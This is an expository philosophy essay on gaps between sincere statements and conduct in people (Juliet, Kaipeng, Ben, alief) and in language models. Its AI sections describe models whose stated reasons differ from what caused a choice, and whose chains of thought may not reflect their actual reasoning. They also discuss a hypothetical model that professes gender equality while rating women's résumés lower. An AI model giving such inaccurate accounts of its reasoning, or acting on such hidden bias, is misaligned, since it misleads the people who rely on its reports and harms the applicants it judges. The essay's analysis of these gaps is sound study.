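# When AI models say one thing and do another: comparisons with implicit bias, alief and absent-mindedness in people

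## What does it mean for words and conduct to come apart?

People often sincerely state a view and then act as though it were false. A teacher who argues for equality gives some students lower marks because of who they are. A commuter who knows a road is closed drives up to the barrier. Philosophers disagree about what such people believe. Psychologists study the tendencies behind many of these cases, including implicit bias (judging or treating members of a group by stereotype, whatever one says about the group) and absent-mindedness (failing to act on something one knows and could state if asked). Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also make statements that do not fit what they go on to do. An assertion–behavior gap is any mismatch between what a person or model states and what that person or model then infers, chooses or does.

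### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three imaginary people whose conduct doesn't match their words, in enough detail that other cases can be compared with them.

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has read the research on race and intelligence critically, finds the case for equality compelling, and often argues for it passionately. Yet on the first day of class, the black students never seem bright to her. An excellent essay from a black student surprises her more than the same essay from a white or Asian student would, although her black students write excellent essays just as often. This bias affects her grading and how she guides discussion. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent, and she expects less wit from a cashier who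 is black. Juliet may know all this about herself and want to change. She sometimes makes a point of reading a black student's comment generously, but nobody can do this all day, and her efforts sometimes become condescending.

Kaipeng finds the Stoics' arguments convincing, can recite them, and sincerely and repeatedly judges that death is not bad. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, and not only at the thought of pain. When a good person dies, he feels regret, only partly for the sake of those who have lost her company. Duty also does not fully explain his efforts to put off his own death.

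Ben reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. He sees at once that he will have to drive another way. The next morning he takes the old route and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same the morning after. He is thirty, so age doesn't explain this. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he talks his spouse into collecting the dry cleaning because he hasn't realized that the new route passes the shop.

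All three make an avowal, a sincere statement of their own view, and then behave as someone with the opposite view would. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a person cannot sincerely assert something without believing it. On that view, calling Juliet sincere would settle in advance what she believes, which is the question in dispute. Schwitzgebel therefore recommends leaving "sincere" at its everyday, unanalyzed meaning. That seems good enough for people, since Juliet means what she says when she argues for equality, whatever else is true of her.

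Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben each fail to act on what they say for a different reason. A stereotype affects how Juliet judges individuals, though her general view stays the same. Kaipeng is afraid. Ben fails to recall a fact when he needs it, although he would state it at once if anybody asked. The remedies therefore differ too. A passenger who said "bridge" at the right junction would get Ben to take the other road, at least that morning. Repeating the arguments to Kaipeng is unlikely to help much, because he already has them ready while he trembles. It is less clear what would help Juliet. Schwitzgebel allows that a rational argument, presented at the right moment, might interfere with one of her reactions, but he also calls her bias stubborn. An experimenter can apply this contrast to a language model by repeating a neglected fact to it and checking whether its conduct changes.

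### Why belief takes more than saying so

A disposition is a tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the general form: if condition C holds, object O will enter state S, or is likely to. C coming to hold is the trigger, and O entering S is the manifestation. Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve (the manifestation) when someone puts it in water (the trigger). It is soluble even while it sits dry in the jar. Likewise, a man may be disposed to lose his temper if his car fails to start, even on a day when it starts.

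Belief looks like this in at least one respect, since Juliet still has her views about intelligence when she is asleep or mowing the lawn. But a belief involves a great many dispositions at once. Gilbert Ryle called such a bundle "multi-track", meaning that one belief shows itself in many kinds of conduct. The standard illustration comes from his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in a passage that Schwitzgebel quotes. Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin says so without hesitation, to herself and to others. She agrees when somebody else says it, objects when somebody denies it, and draws the consequences. According to Ryle, she also skates with care, shudders, tends "to dwell in imagination on possible disasters", and warns anyone else on the ice. A person who kept saying that the ice was thin while practicing jumps in the middle of the pond would have the verbal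 dispositions but few of the others.

On the dispositional account, believing something means having a suitable cluster of dispositions, both verbal and non-verbal. Schwitzgebel sorts these into three groups, using the example of a man who believes that there is beer in his fridge. The man's behavioral dispositions include saying that there is beer and going to the fridge when he wants one. His phenomenal dispositions concern conscious experience, such as the surprise he would feel if he found the shelf empty. His cognitive dispositions include a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief, including the disposition to assert it. Sincerely saying something is good evidence of believing it because people who say it usually have the other dispositions too. Juliet lacks many of them, and philosophers have at least five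 competing answers about what she believes.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this account, which they take to claim that having the right dispositions is enough for having the belief. On their own theory, a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation. We can see why conduct matters without choosing between these theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* describes beliefs as typically leading people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true, and to treat the content of those beliefs as true when they reason. So if contrary conduct counts against Juliet's egalitarian belief, it counts against it on more than one theory of what a belief is.

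A mismatch between words and conduct does not always count against a belief. Dispositions hold only other things being equal, and a person can have an excuse for not acting in character. Ryle's skater may fail to warn the others because she has not seen them, or because she would enjoy watching them fall through, and neither fact casts doubt on what she thinks about the ice. The owner of the beer may deny having any because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule separates the excuses from the real exceptions, but as a rough guide he suggests asking how widely the person departs from the pattern. The stingy man departs from it only while a thirsty guest is in the room, and in private he still thinks of the beer as there. Juliet departs from it in her feelings, grading, hiring decisions and small talk. Even Ben's mistake affects his timekeeping and his plans for the dry cleaning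 as well as his route. The same guide applies to language models. One odd output may have a local cause, such as an ambiguous question, and only a pattern across many tasks would make a case that resembles Juliet's.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a system of many simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it adds a likely token and repeats the process with the longer text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the making of a chatbot into two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a body of text and code that often contains trillions of words. The resulting model continues a passage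 plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then shapes how it answers, refuses and acts. Developers train it first on sample prompts and responses, then on answers that people have ranked, so that it favors helpful, honest and harmless ones.

Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from pretraining that a model only predicts tokens. Post-training gives it other functions, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. The two stages also matter for the assertion–behavior gap, because developers rank and correct outputs like a chatbot's answer when a user asks whether some stereotype is true. Only an experiment can show whether the same correction reaches the model's choice between two job applicants when nobody has mentioned stereotypes.

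Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer or action. This lets them solve problems with many successive steps that they could not solve in a single pass through the network. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which the content and logical validity of the written steps had surprisingly little connection with whether the final answer was right. A chain of thought may therefore not be an accurate record of how the model got to its answer, and, like any other statement the model makes, it may not match what the model does.

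An agent is a language model that answers and also takes actions, through software tools or in some environment. Its conduct is easier to compare with its words because its actions have effects outside the conversation.

With AI, it also helps to distinguish a model from an instance, a distinction that has no counterpart in the stories of Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben. A model, in the strict sense, consists of an architecture (the way the network is wired) and a set of weights, and a single model takes part in a vast number of conversations at the same time. An instance is one run of a model with one particular text in its context, wherever the computing happens. Counting machines is of little use for telling instances apart, because successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, while one processor handles several conversations in parallel (Beckmann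 and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, likewise argues that a user's conversational partner is best understood as a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, not as the abstract model.

Juliet both defends equality and grades the essays. With a language model, one instance may make the statement while another, which never had that statement in its context, makes the contrary choice. The mismatch is still evidence about the model, since the same weights produced both outputs. But it resembles Juliet's case less than a mismatch within a single conversation, where the model's earlier statement is in its context when it acts.

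### Three ways for a model's words to miss

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text. In three of its failed moves, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, although it correctly answered, when asked about the same maze, that this direction was blocked. This looks like the case of Ben at the bridge. However, the answers came from a separate run, so they show that the model could extract the fact from the maze, but not whether the instance that moved used it.

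In the maze, the conflict is between what the agent says and what it does in its environment. Its report about its surroundings and its next move are separate pieces of evidence, and the experimenter, who knows the true layout, can tell which was wrong.

A model's statements and decisions can also conflict when it has no environment to act in. An experimenter asks the model for a general view, or for the probability of some event, and separately has it make a choice that this view or probability should affect. Juliet's hiring committee is the human equivalent. Such gaps are not universal. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single stated probability from a highly capable model is a good guide to its other outputs, and that weaker models' stated probabilities are considerably poorer guides.

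A model's stated reason for a choice can also differ from what caused the choice. Suppose that a model recommends one applicant over another and cites her experience, but would have recommended the other if the two had swapped names. The recommendation may be consistent with everything the model has said about the job, but the explanation is false. Similarly, if a student asked Juliet about a low mark, she would presumably talk about the essay's argument, and she would mean it. This gap is harder to establish than a mismatch between two outputs, because the experimenter must find out what caused the choice, usually by changing one detail of the input and seeing whether the choice changes.

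The model in the maze may not have "believed" that the way was blocked, because it is disputed whether language models have beliefs at all. Millière and Buckner describe a range of positions, from the view that talk of a model's beliefs is a category error to the view that ordinary practice justifies it in the literal sense. Between them are philosophers who grant that models have internal representations but doubt that these amount to stable beliefs, partly because answers shift with the wording of the prompt. Schwitzgebel's cluster also has a phenomenal part, such as feeling surprise at an empty fridge, and nobody has shown that a model feels such surprise. Okcu and colleagues use "belief" as an operational term for what they measure and disclaim any implication of human-like cognition. Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs". Applied to a model, "belief" is therefore a provisional term for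 a pattern in what the model states, infers and does, and a model whose statements and actions diverge may lack even that pattern.

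## What does a person believe whose conduct contradicts a sincere statement?

Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right either to say that Juliet believes the races are intellectually equal or to deny it. He calls this in-between believing. He introduced the idea in *In-Between Believing* (2001), which applies it to anyone whom neither "believes" nor "fails to believe" describes accurately, and claims that such people are common. He has an argument for this answer, and each of the four rival answers has to reject some part of that argument.

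### From a cluster of dispositions to in-between cases

Suppose that belief is a cluster of dispositions, and that a person can have an excuse for departing from it. Not every departure can be excused. If we could excuse anything Juliet did, "Juliet believes that the races are equal" would be compatible with every possible way of treating her students, and we would learn nothing about her from it. Schwitzgebel suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse when accepting it would make the generalization useless. Some departures must therefore mean that the person lacks some of the dispositions in the cluster.

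No law of nature requires the dispositions in a cluster to occur together, so a person can have enough of them that we can't dismiss the belief, but too few to match it fully. There is a wide range of such cases, and they differ in kind as well as in amount, because two people may lack quite different dispositions. If no sharp line separates believing from not believing, "believes" is a vague word, like "tall", and some people will be borderline cases.

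Schwitzgebel compares such cases to everyday questions whose best short answer depends on who is asking. His computer is almost always stable but tends to crash soon after he has printed something. He can tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, but he should tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. Anyone with time for a full answer would say when it crashes and when it doesn't. The same is true of whether Villia is honest, since she is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, and of whether Juliet believes in equality. Someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can be told that she does, but a black student who is deciding whether to take her class needs to hear that she doesn't. Each answer shortens a fuller description, and in Schwitzgebel's view, once we know all of Juliet's dispositions, there is no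 further fact about what she *really* believes.

Rejecting the dispositional account of belief isn't enough to rule out cases in which a person only partly believes something. Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects, and a state can have some of these without the rest. Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner representation that the mind uses in a belief-like way, and the mind may use one that way only some of the time. Schwitzgebel admits that talk of a "belief box" in the head suggests that a person either has a belief or lacks it, but he blames the metaphor rather than the theory.

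The argument shows that there are in-between cases, but it leaves open whether Juliet is one of them. The answer depends on which dispositions belong in the cluster and how much each one counts, and most of his disagreement with his rivals is about these two questions.

Ben is a harder case for Schwitzgebel than Juliet. When Ben reads the email, all his dispositions may briefly fit the belief that the bridge is closed, and he then fully believes it. His dispositions don't stay that way, so Schwitzgebel tentatively suggests that Ben moves back and forth between full belief and an in-between state. However, Ben's wife could fairly say, "You know the bridge is closed", and most epistemologists hold that nobody can know something without believing it. Schwitzgebel rejects that principle. On his view, knowledge is a capacity while belief is a tendency, so Ben can know all along that the bridge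 is closed without steadily believing it. He reports that his research with Blake Myers-Schulz found that other people share this intuition to some extent. Even so, one case of absent-mindedness is a weak reason to give up a principle that most epistemologists accept.

### Why a degree of confidence is not enough

Many people first think that Juliet is less than certain about equality. Belief comes in degrees, which theorists often represent by a number from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it's true). Perhaps Juliet believes in equality to degree 0.6, and we need no special category for her.

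Schwitzgebel answers by describing two other imaginary people. Ellen, who took four years of Spanish in high school, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, and she sincerely denies that her own son has any such problem. But when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is frightened, accuses him, and sees through his denials.

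A person who is 0.6 confident of something, such as the result of an election, says "probably" and isn't very surprised to be wrong. Geraldine doesn't hedge at lunch or at two in the morning, so an average of her confidence at those times wouldn't predict her behavior at either. Averaging would also make different people look alike. Suppose a colleague of Juliet's has read the same research, thinks the case for equality is a little better than the case against, and grades with perfect fairness. We might assign the two professors the same degree of confidence, although Juliet is more confident in debate and her colleague grades more fairly.

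Forgetting provides another example. When Schwitzgebel wrote the paper, he was gradually forgetting the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley and could recall it only with a prompt. Depending on the prompt, he could be completely sure of the number or have no idea what it was. Ben's trouble looks similar, and it would be wrong to describe him as 60 percent confident that the bridge is closed.

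### A degree of belief that moves

A degree of belief might still describe these cases if it could change. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, points out that degrees of belief depend on background information. If D(p, B) is a person's degree of belief in p given information B, then D(p, B) = 0 is consistent with D(p, B₁) = 1, and someone who has both will confidently deny p in one setting and confidently assert it in another. This fits Geraldine fairly well, because bloodshot eyes are evidence, but it fits Ben less well, since he learns nothing on the way to his car that suggests the bridge has reopened. His case needs a looser idea, which Rowbottom also proposes, that a degree of belief may be unstable and may change with things that aren't evidence, such as mood. In-between believing would then just be having a degree of belief that is highly sensitive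 to context.

Rowbottom also objects to the dispositional account itself. Schwitzgebel says that a belief ascription becomes more apt as a person has a greater proportion of the relevant dispositions, but if the list of dispositions has no end, it is unclear what this is a proportion of. Schwitzgebel can reply that nobody has a finite list of honest acts either, yet we still call Villia mostly honest. That seems fair, though it means we can't measure exactly how closely a person's dispositions match a belief.

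Schwitzgebel has two objections to the shifting view. First, it leaves unclear what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. We want to be able to say what her attitude is in general, not just at the moment, as we would if we were asking whether she is jogging. Second, he thinks the two sides of Juliet can show at once. She might undervalue a black student's essay in defense of racial equality while grading it, yet agree with its conclusion.

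Rowbottom answers both points in a later paper, *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* Juliet's degree of belief need not change every time her situation does. It may stay the same while she mows, washes the dishes or sleeps, and drop only when something triggers it, such as meeting a black student. As for her attitude "in general", every statement about what someone believes applies to an unstated range of circumstances. For example, we don't expect beliefs to survive severe brain damage. Rowbottom also doubts that the two sides show at once in the essay case. People can be wrong about their own degrees of belief, so it may seem to Juliet that she accepts equality while her actual degree of belief is low enough to explain her grading. Or her degree of belief may rise and fall too quickly for her to notice by introspection.

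I find the first answer persuasive, but it brings the two views close together. — 

Saying that Juliet's degree of belief is high on the lawn and falls when she meets black students already lists her responses and the conditions that produce them, as Schwitzgebel recommends. On the second answer, her degree of belief can be low even while she sincerely argues for equality. The explanation then no longer involves a shift, and implies instead that her conduct shows what she believes and her judgment misleads her. Rowbottom acknowledges that very fast fluctuation would be hard to tell apart from a steady but divided set of dispositions. He claims only that shifting is a live possibility in Juliet's case, and he expects different real people to need different explanations.

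### Judgment against conduct

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler say that Juliet simply believes in equality. As Schwitzgebel reports their reasoning, belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Juliet formed her view by studying the research, and better research could presumably change it. Her automatic reactions come from what Gendler calls alief, not from belief.

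Zimmerman also argues from the way we criticize people. He describes a man who absent-mindedly carries his trash to the spot where the basket used to stand. It would be silly to call this man ignorant or to try to convince him that the basket has moved, but both would make sense if he believed it was still there. The same is true of Ben, who doesn't need to be persuaded.

Schwitzgebel agrees about the silliness but thinks our reactions support both sides. Ben may well call himself stupid for thinking the bridge was open. We can praise Juliet for her grasp of the evidence, but hardly for deep egalitarian convictions, and someone who knows her well might say she doesn't believe in equality "deep down". I think Schwitzgebel's better point is that the unreflective side includes judgments as well as flinches and habits. Juliet consciously judges that this student isn't bright, and Ben judges that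 the dry cleaner is out of his way. So even if we separate thinking from mere habit, some of the contrary evidence falls under thinking.

A defender of Zimmerman and Gendler could accept all of that. Judging one student to be dull is different from judging that black people are less intelligent, and Juliet never draws the general conclusion. Her particular judgments could be beliefs distorted by a stereotype, while her general belief stays intact. Schwitzgebel also concedes narrow cases, agreeing that a person who trembles on a high glass floor still believes it will hold, because little besides the trembling is out of line with that belief. The dispute is about how many of a person's responses must be out of line before the belief itself is affected.

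David Hunter takes the opposite view, that belief follows conduct. He defines believing something as being disposed to act and react in ways that would advance one's plans if it were true. By this definition, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent. Hunter calls this an alienated belief, one that the believer herself judges to be false or unjustified, and he models it on the smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. There is a good case for this view, since Juliet's students and co-workers have to deal with her daily behavior, and her reflective moments are rare. Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose between the two simple answers, he would lean toward this one.

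He notices that nobody says things like "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but that belief is false", which sounds nearly as odd as "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." This is weak evidence, since a sentence can be strange to say and still describe a possible state of affairs, and he admits that his own view also makes for unnatural speech. His stronger objection uses Hunter's definition. Rejecting a claim is itself an action, so when Juliet argues for equality, she acts as someone would if equality were true. She therefore has only part of the disposition that Hunter requires for the belief she rejects, and the same would hold for anyone with an alienated belief, which would make it always an in-between belief.

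Hunter holds instead that being alienated from a belief is different from half-believing it. A smoker's disapproval of his craving doesn't weaken it. But the comparison between belief and desire seems to fail here, because someone who judges a claim to be false lacks one of the central dispositions of someone who believes it.

A later paper, *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, recommends an account of belief based on action. It examines two tests that would keep Juliet's reactions from counting as beliefs: whether a state responds to evidence, and whether it combines with other beliefs in inference. It argues that our mental states meet both tests imperfectly.

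### Could Juliet believe both?

Perhaps Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they are not. This follows if sincerely asserting something is enough for believing it, and so is a settled pattern of spontaneous reactions. Schwitzgebel tentatively attributes this position to Brie Gertler. It has the advantage of taking both kinds of evidence at face value.

Schwitzgebel considers the view that Juliet, whose conduct contradicts her sincere egalitarian statements, believes both those statements and their opposites. He says that he understands this about as well as he would understand someone who called his computer both reliable and unreliable. We can clarify it by specifying the respects in which Juliet is egalitarian and those in which she is not, but then those details supply all the information. On his own account of belief, no one could fully believe a claim and its opposite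 at the same time, because each belief requires dispositions that the other excludes. He mentions this only briefly, since a critic who rejects the account has no reason to accept the consequence.

Fred Sommers tries to specify the respects by distinguishing taking the world to be a certain way, as an animal without language might, from regarding a proposition as true. An atheist who prays in a foxhole takes the world to be one in which God exists, without regarding the proposition that God exists as true. But Juliet's wordless reactions are themselves divided, since blatant racism repels her viscerally. Ben's may be too. He might follow the car in front of him if it turned off toward the detour but head for the bridge if it went straight on, without thinking about a proposition in either case.

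The idea that both beliefs are present has since been developed using a fragmented model of the mind, in which a person has several separate bodies of belief and different situations activate different ones. *Implicit Attitudes Are (Probably) Beliefs* (2021), a chapter with an abstract on PhilPeople, uses such a model to argue that the attitudes behind implicit bias are beliefs. The model makes clear what it means to hold both beliefs, and it accounts for the lawn example because a belief can exist while it is inactive. Schwitzgebel had argued in 2010 that a representation in one subsystem isn't enough for belief, since the early stages of vision are full of representations that nobody would call beliefs. On his view, a belief needs broader integration with the rest of the mind. A fragmentation theorist will say that integration within a fragment is enough, and how much integration a belief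 needs is still in dispute.

### Five verdicts on Juliet and Ben

These philosophers used their own examples, except for Rowbottom, who discusses Juliet. The table applies their views to Juliet and Ben, as Schwitzgebel does.

| What settles belief | Juliet | Ben, driving toward the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cluster (Schwitzgebel) | In between believing and not believing in equality | In between, though he knows that the bridge is closed |
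| Judgment (Zimmerman, Gendler) | Believes in equality; something else drives her grading | Believes that the bridge is closed; habit drives the car |
| Conduct (Hunter) | Believes that black people are less intelligent, and rejects that belief | Believes that the bridge is open |
| The present context (Rowbottom) | Believes in equality when she debates; may not when she meets black students | Had a high degree of belief in the closure when he read the email; has a low one now |
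| Either judgment or conduct (Gertler) | Believes in equality and in inequality | Believes that the bridge is closed and that it is open |

The judgment view fits Ben best. A reminder from a passenger restores all his dispositions at once, as we would expect if he had the belief but failed to use it. The conduct view fits him worst, because it gives him a belief that he would drop, with embarrassment, as soon as anyone mentioned the bridge. The judgment view fits Juliet less well. Reminding her of her egalitarian opinions achieves little, since she may be expressing them as she grades, and saying only that she believes in equality leaves out most of what her students would want to know. In-between believing describes her better than any of the simple answers, though Ben's case doesn't seem to require it.

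### What belief ascriptions are for

All five parties could agree on every fact about what Juliet says, feels and does, so the dispute is partly verbal, as Schwitzgebel concedes. He still thinks the words matter. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017; in print 2021), he argues that when the facts allow more than one way of classifying a case, we should choose the way that serves us best.

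His example is Daniel, a philosophy graduate student who sincerely and passionately says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. Daniel tips generously and tries to be nice, but the niceness is forced. He corners a man clearing tables at a diner to tell him that his work is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and they both feel how false it sounds. He steps aside in hallways for people in good suits. If a laborer had the roomy exit-row seat on a plane and an engineer had the cramped middle one, Daniel might briefly feel that something was wrong.

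Schwitzgebel thinks that because "belief" is one of the central words in philosophy, we should use it for the most important thing it could plausibly name. For him, this is the overall way a person acts and reacts, rather than what the person would endorse on reflection, which we can call "judgment". He also worries that equating belief with judgment flatters us. It would let Daniel conclude that he has the admirable belief just by consulting his opinions, whereas if belief includes conduct, he has to look at how he treats people.

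The chapter distinguishes two uses of belief ascriptions. One is testimonial, reporting what a person would say, and the other is predicting and explaining the rest of what the person does. Usually a single ascription serves both. If Schwitzgebel believes that class starts at two, he will say so and turn up at two. Daniel's conduct does not match what he says, so a single ascription cannot serve both uses. His grandmother has the second use in mind when she asks whether he really believes all his fine talk. When somebody asks Daniel for his opinion of the working poor, his answer is testimonial, and "kind of" would be misleading. Schwitzgebel counts this as a drawback of his proposal.

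He also considers the worry that it would be kinder and more effective to tell Daniel that of course he believes in equal respect, and then point out the reactions that don't fit. Some evidence suggests that crediting people with virtues they only partly have can help them improve, but other evidence favors frank confrontation, and he regards the question as open.

A supporter of the judgment view can reply that Daniel could examine his conduct just as strictly if he kept "belief" for his opinions and asked separately whether he lives up to them. Schwitzgebel answers that people will skip this examination if it is an extra step, while his own usage makes it part of asking what one believes. That is a guess about the effects of vocabulary, and he calls such claims conjectural. The distinction between the two jobs is more secure, because it holds whichever word we choose. It also explains why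 a yes that satisfies an interviewer may be useless to a student or a waiter.

### Superficialism and belief*

Schwitzgebel brings the same concern with what belief ascriptions are for to machines. His *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025) argues that surface facts entirely determine what someone believes. These facts include conscious experience and inference as well as behavior, but exclude underlying brain states and the low-level design of a program. On this view, belief resembles extraversion. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but being an extravert consists in the outgoing pattern, which a creature with very different insides could share.

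Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both find plaid dungarees hideous. Both avoid the dungarees, recoil from them and think a little less of people who wear them. Suppose Jordan's inner architecture turns out to differ from Trina's, and we decide to say that she believes the dungarees are hideous while he "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a third word for what the two have in common, and we would use that word for nearly all purposes. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already had that meaning, or should have had it.

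Schwitzgebel counts experience among the surface features that make up belief, so a system with no experience could at best be an in-between believer, however well it behaved. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, also read his earlier account as including experience, but they prefer theories of belief that do not require it. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while we were still unsure whether they were conscious.

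Schwitzgebel doesn't expect agreement soon about whether machines are conscious, and people will need to talk about them in the meantime. He therefore introduces belief*, with an asterisk, which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. A system has it if it has the right behavioral dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that we can define through behavior. For a language model to believe* a claim, roughly, it should do the following:

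- state the claim consistently when someone asks about it directly;
- state it, or something that fits it, frequently when it bears on other text that the model is producing;
- rarely deny it, profess ignorance of it, or deny what plainly follows from it;
- commonly draw the conclusions that follow from it and from the model's other beliefs*, when those conclusions matter to what comes next;
- keep these dispositions fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

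In March 2025 Schwitzgebel tried some questions on two models that have since been superseded. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs to waffles, and sometimes declined to choose. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply it answered iron, then listed the elements in the correct order and concluded that the answer was cobalt, which is right. Schwitzgebel judged that the models probably had no beliefs* on such matters. He thought they were stable enough on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to count as believing it. These few informal trials illustrate the conditions but don't show what current models do.

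A model can be divided even when its behavior is stable. It might always say, when asked, that women and men make equally good engineers, yet reliably rate a résumé lower when the name on it is a woman's. Such a model meets the conditions about direct questions and stability. It fails the conditions about relevance and inference, because the claim it states has no effect on its ratings, to which the claim is plainly relevant. So it doesn't fully believe* that women and men are equally good engineers. It doesn't believe* the opposite either, since it denies that whenever anyone raises it. By Schwitzgebel's own standards, it is an in-between case even if we set consciousness aside. If it has no experience, that is a separate reason it falls short of belief in the full sense.

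The conditions include the words "frequently" and "commonly", so an occasional lapse wouldn't lead to this verdict. A model that fails only once to use a fact it can state may still believe* it. We might say the same of Ben if he had taken the wrong road only once.

For everyday purposes, Schwitzgebel asks only that an ascription of belief* be good enough for its intended use. Someone who wants to know what the imaginary model will answer in a chat can say that it believes* in equality, but an employer about to let it sort applications should not. If researchers looked inside the network and found a state that seemed to encode "women are worse engineers", a representationalist might conclude that they had discovered what the model believed all along. For a superficialist, the state could explain why the model's dispositions are divided, but the model would still be an in-between case of belief*.

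## What is alief, and is it different from belief?

Gendler and Zimmerman can say that Juliet simply believes in racial equality only if something other than belief drives her grading. Gendler calls this alief, an automatic, habitual state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. An alief can conflict with what the person believes, so if aliefs exist, they can explain how Juliet treats her students even though she believes in racial equality. If aliefs are beliefs under a new name, then either she holds contradictory beliefs or we need Schwitzgebel's in-between answer.

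### Representation, feeling and readiness to act

Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. A newspaper reporter watched one visitor cling to the side wall and a security guard, not daring to move toward the transparent center. Bolder visitors walk out to the center. Gendler argues that they must believe the walkway will hold, since nobody with the least doubt would willingly step onto it. Yet they also alieve something that she puts roughly as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

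This alief has three parts: the look of a cliff edge, fear, and the body's preparation to back away. Gendler defines a typical alief as a mental state with "associatively linked" content of these three kinds, meaning that the parts tend to become active together. Because the third part is only preparation, a visitor can have the alief and keep walking. An alief can also be inactive. Someone who would be frightened by the sight of the drop has the alief as a disposition even at home in bed, and it becomes active when she looks down through the glass. In a companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), Gendler describes alief more briefly as an innate or habitual tendency to respond in a certain way to an apparent stimulus. For the visitor, the apparent stimulus is empty air, because that is what the floor looks like.

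In *Gendler on alief*, Nagel (2011) questions why we should treat the three parts as one state when they seem to follow one another. The sight of the drop causes anxiety, and the anxiety makes the visitor hesitate, so explaining the steps separately might work just as well. Gendler replies that we need three words to describe an alief only because of the vocabulary we have. For example, a baby's response to its mother may combine recognition, comfort and a readiness to drink before the baby has any separate beliefs and desires. Nagel finds it plausible that such responses come in bundles, but she thinks the bundles need their own name only if they work differently from beliefs and desires.

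Most of Gendler's examples of disgust come from the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one of his studies, people ate a piece of chocolate fudge, and the experimenter then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc and the other like realistic dog feces. The participants knew that the pieces had the same ingredients, but they were strikingly reluctant to eat the feces-shaped piece. Rozin also found that people are reluctant to eat soup from a brand-new bedpan, even though they say without hesitation that it is clean when asked directly, and that they throw darts less accurately at a picture of someone they like than at a neutral face.

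In another example, Gendler describes flying to a meeting in Baltimore and finding at the airport that she had left her wallet at home in New Haven. When she arrived, a friend lent her some cash. She thanked him, explained that she needed so much because she didn't have her wallet, and began to search her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She felt little as she did this, perhaps a mild concern for the money, so the three parts of an alief need not be equally prominent. Her mistake resembles Ben's when he drives toward the closed bridge, except that Ben has stopped thinking about the closure, whereas Gendler was saying that she didn't have her wallet as she reached into her bag for it.

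### Why Gendler thinks that these states are not beliefs

Gendler first rules out some more familiar explanations. The visitor on the Skywalk isn't trying to fool anyone, and she isn't deceiving herself, since she readily says that the glass is safe. She doesn't seem to be in doubt either. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may suspect that it will rain and hope for the best, but the person who throws a dart at a friend's picture isn't relieved afterwards to hear that the friend is unhurt. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because people hesitate over the bedpan even while giving their full attention to the thought that it is sterile.

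The philosopher H. H. Price had proposed another explanation, half-belief. His example is a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but who goes straight under it without qualms when he is late for a train. Price concludes that a half-belief is something a person throws off when circumstances change. Gendler accepts this explanation for ladders but not for glass floors. She thinks that if her child were in danger on the far side of a deep chasm, she would cross a glass bridge, certain of arriving safely, but would still shudder. In principle, then, raising the stakes can distinguish the two, because it should remove a half-belief, while an alief should persist even when the person overrides it.

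Gendler's positive argument is that belief, imagination and alief change in different ways. People normally give up a belief when they learn that it is false, but they can go on imagining something they know is false without being at fault. An alief may also persist after a person learns the truth, but then something is wrong, because the person's reactions no longer fit their view of the world. People also can't choose their aliefs as they can choose what to imagine, because aliefs depend on associations formed by their own experience or that of their ancestors.

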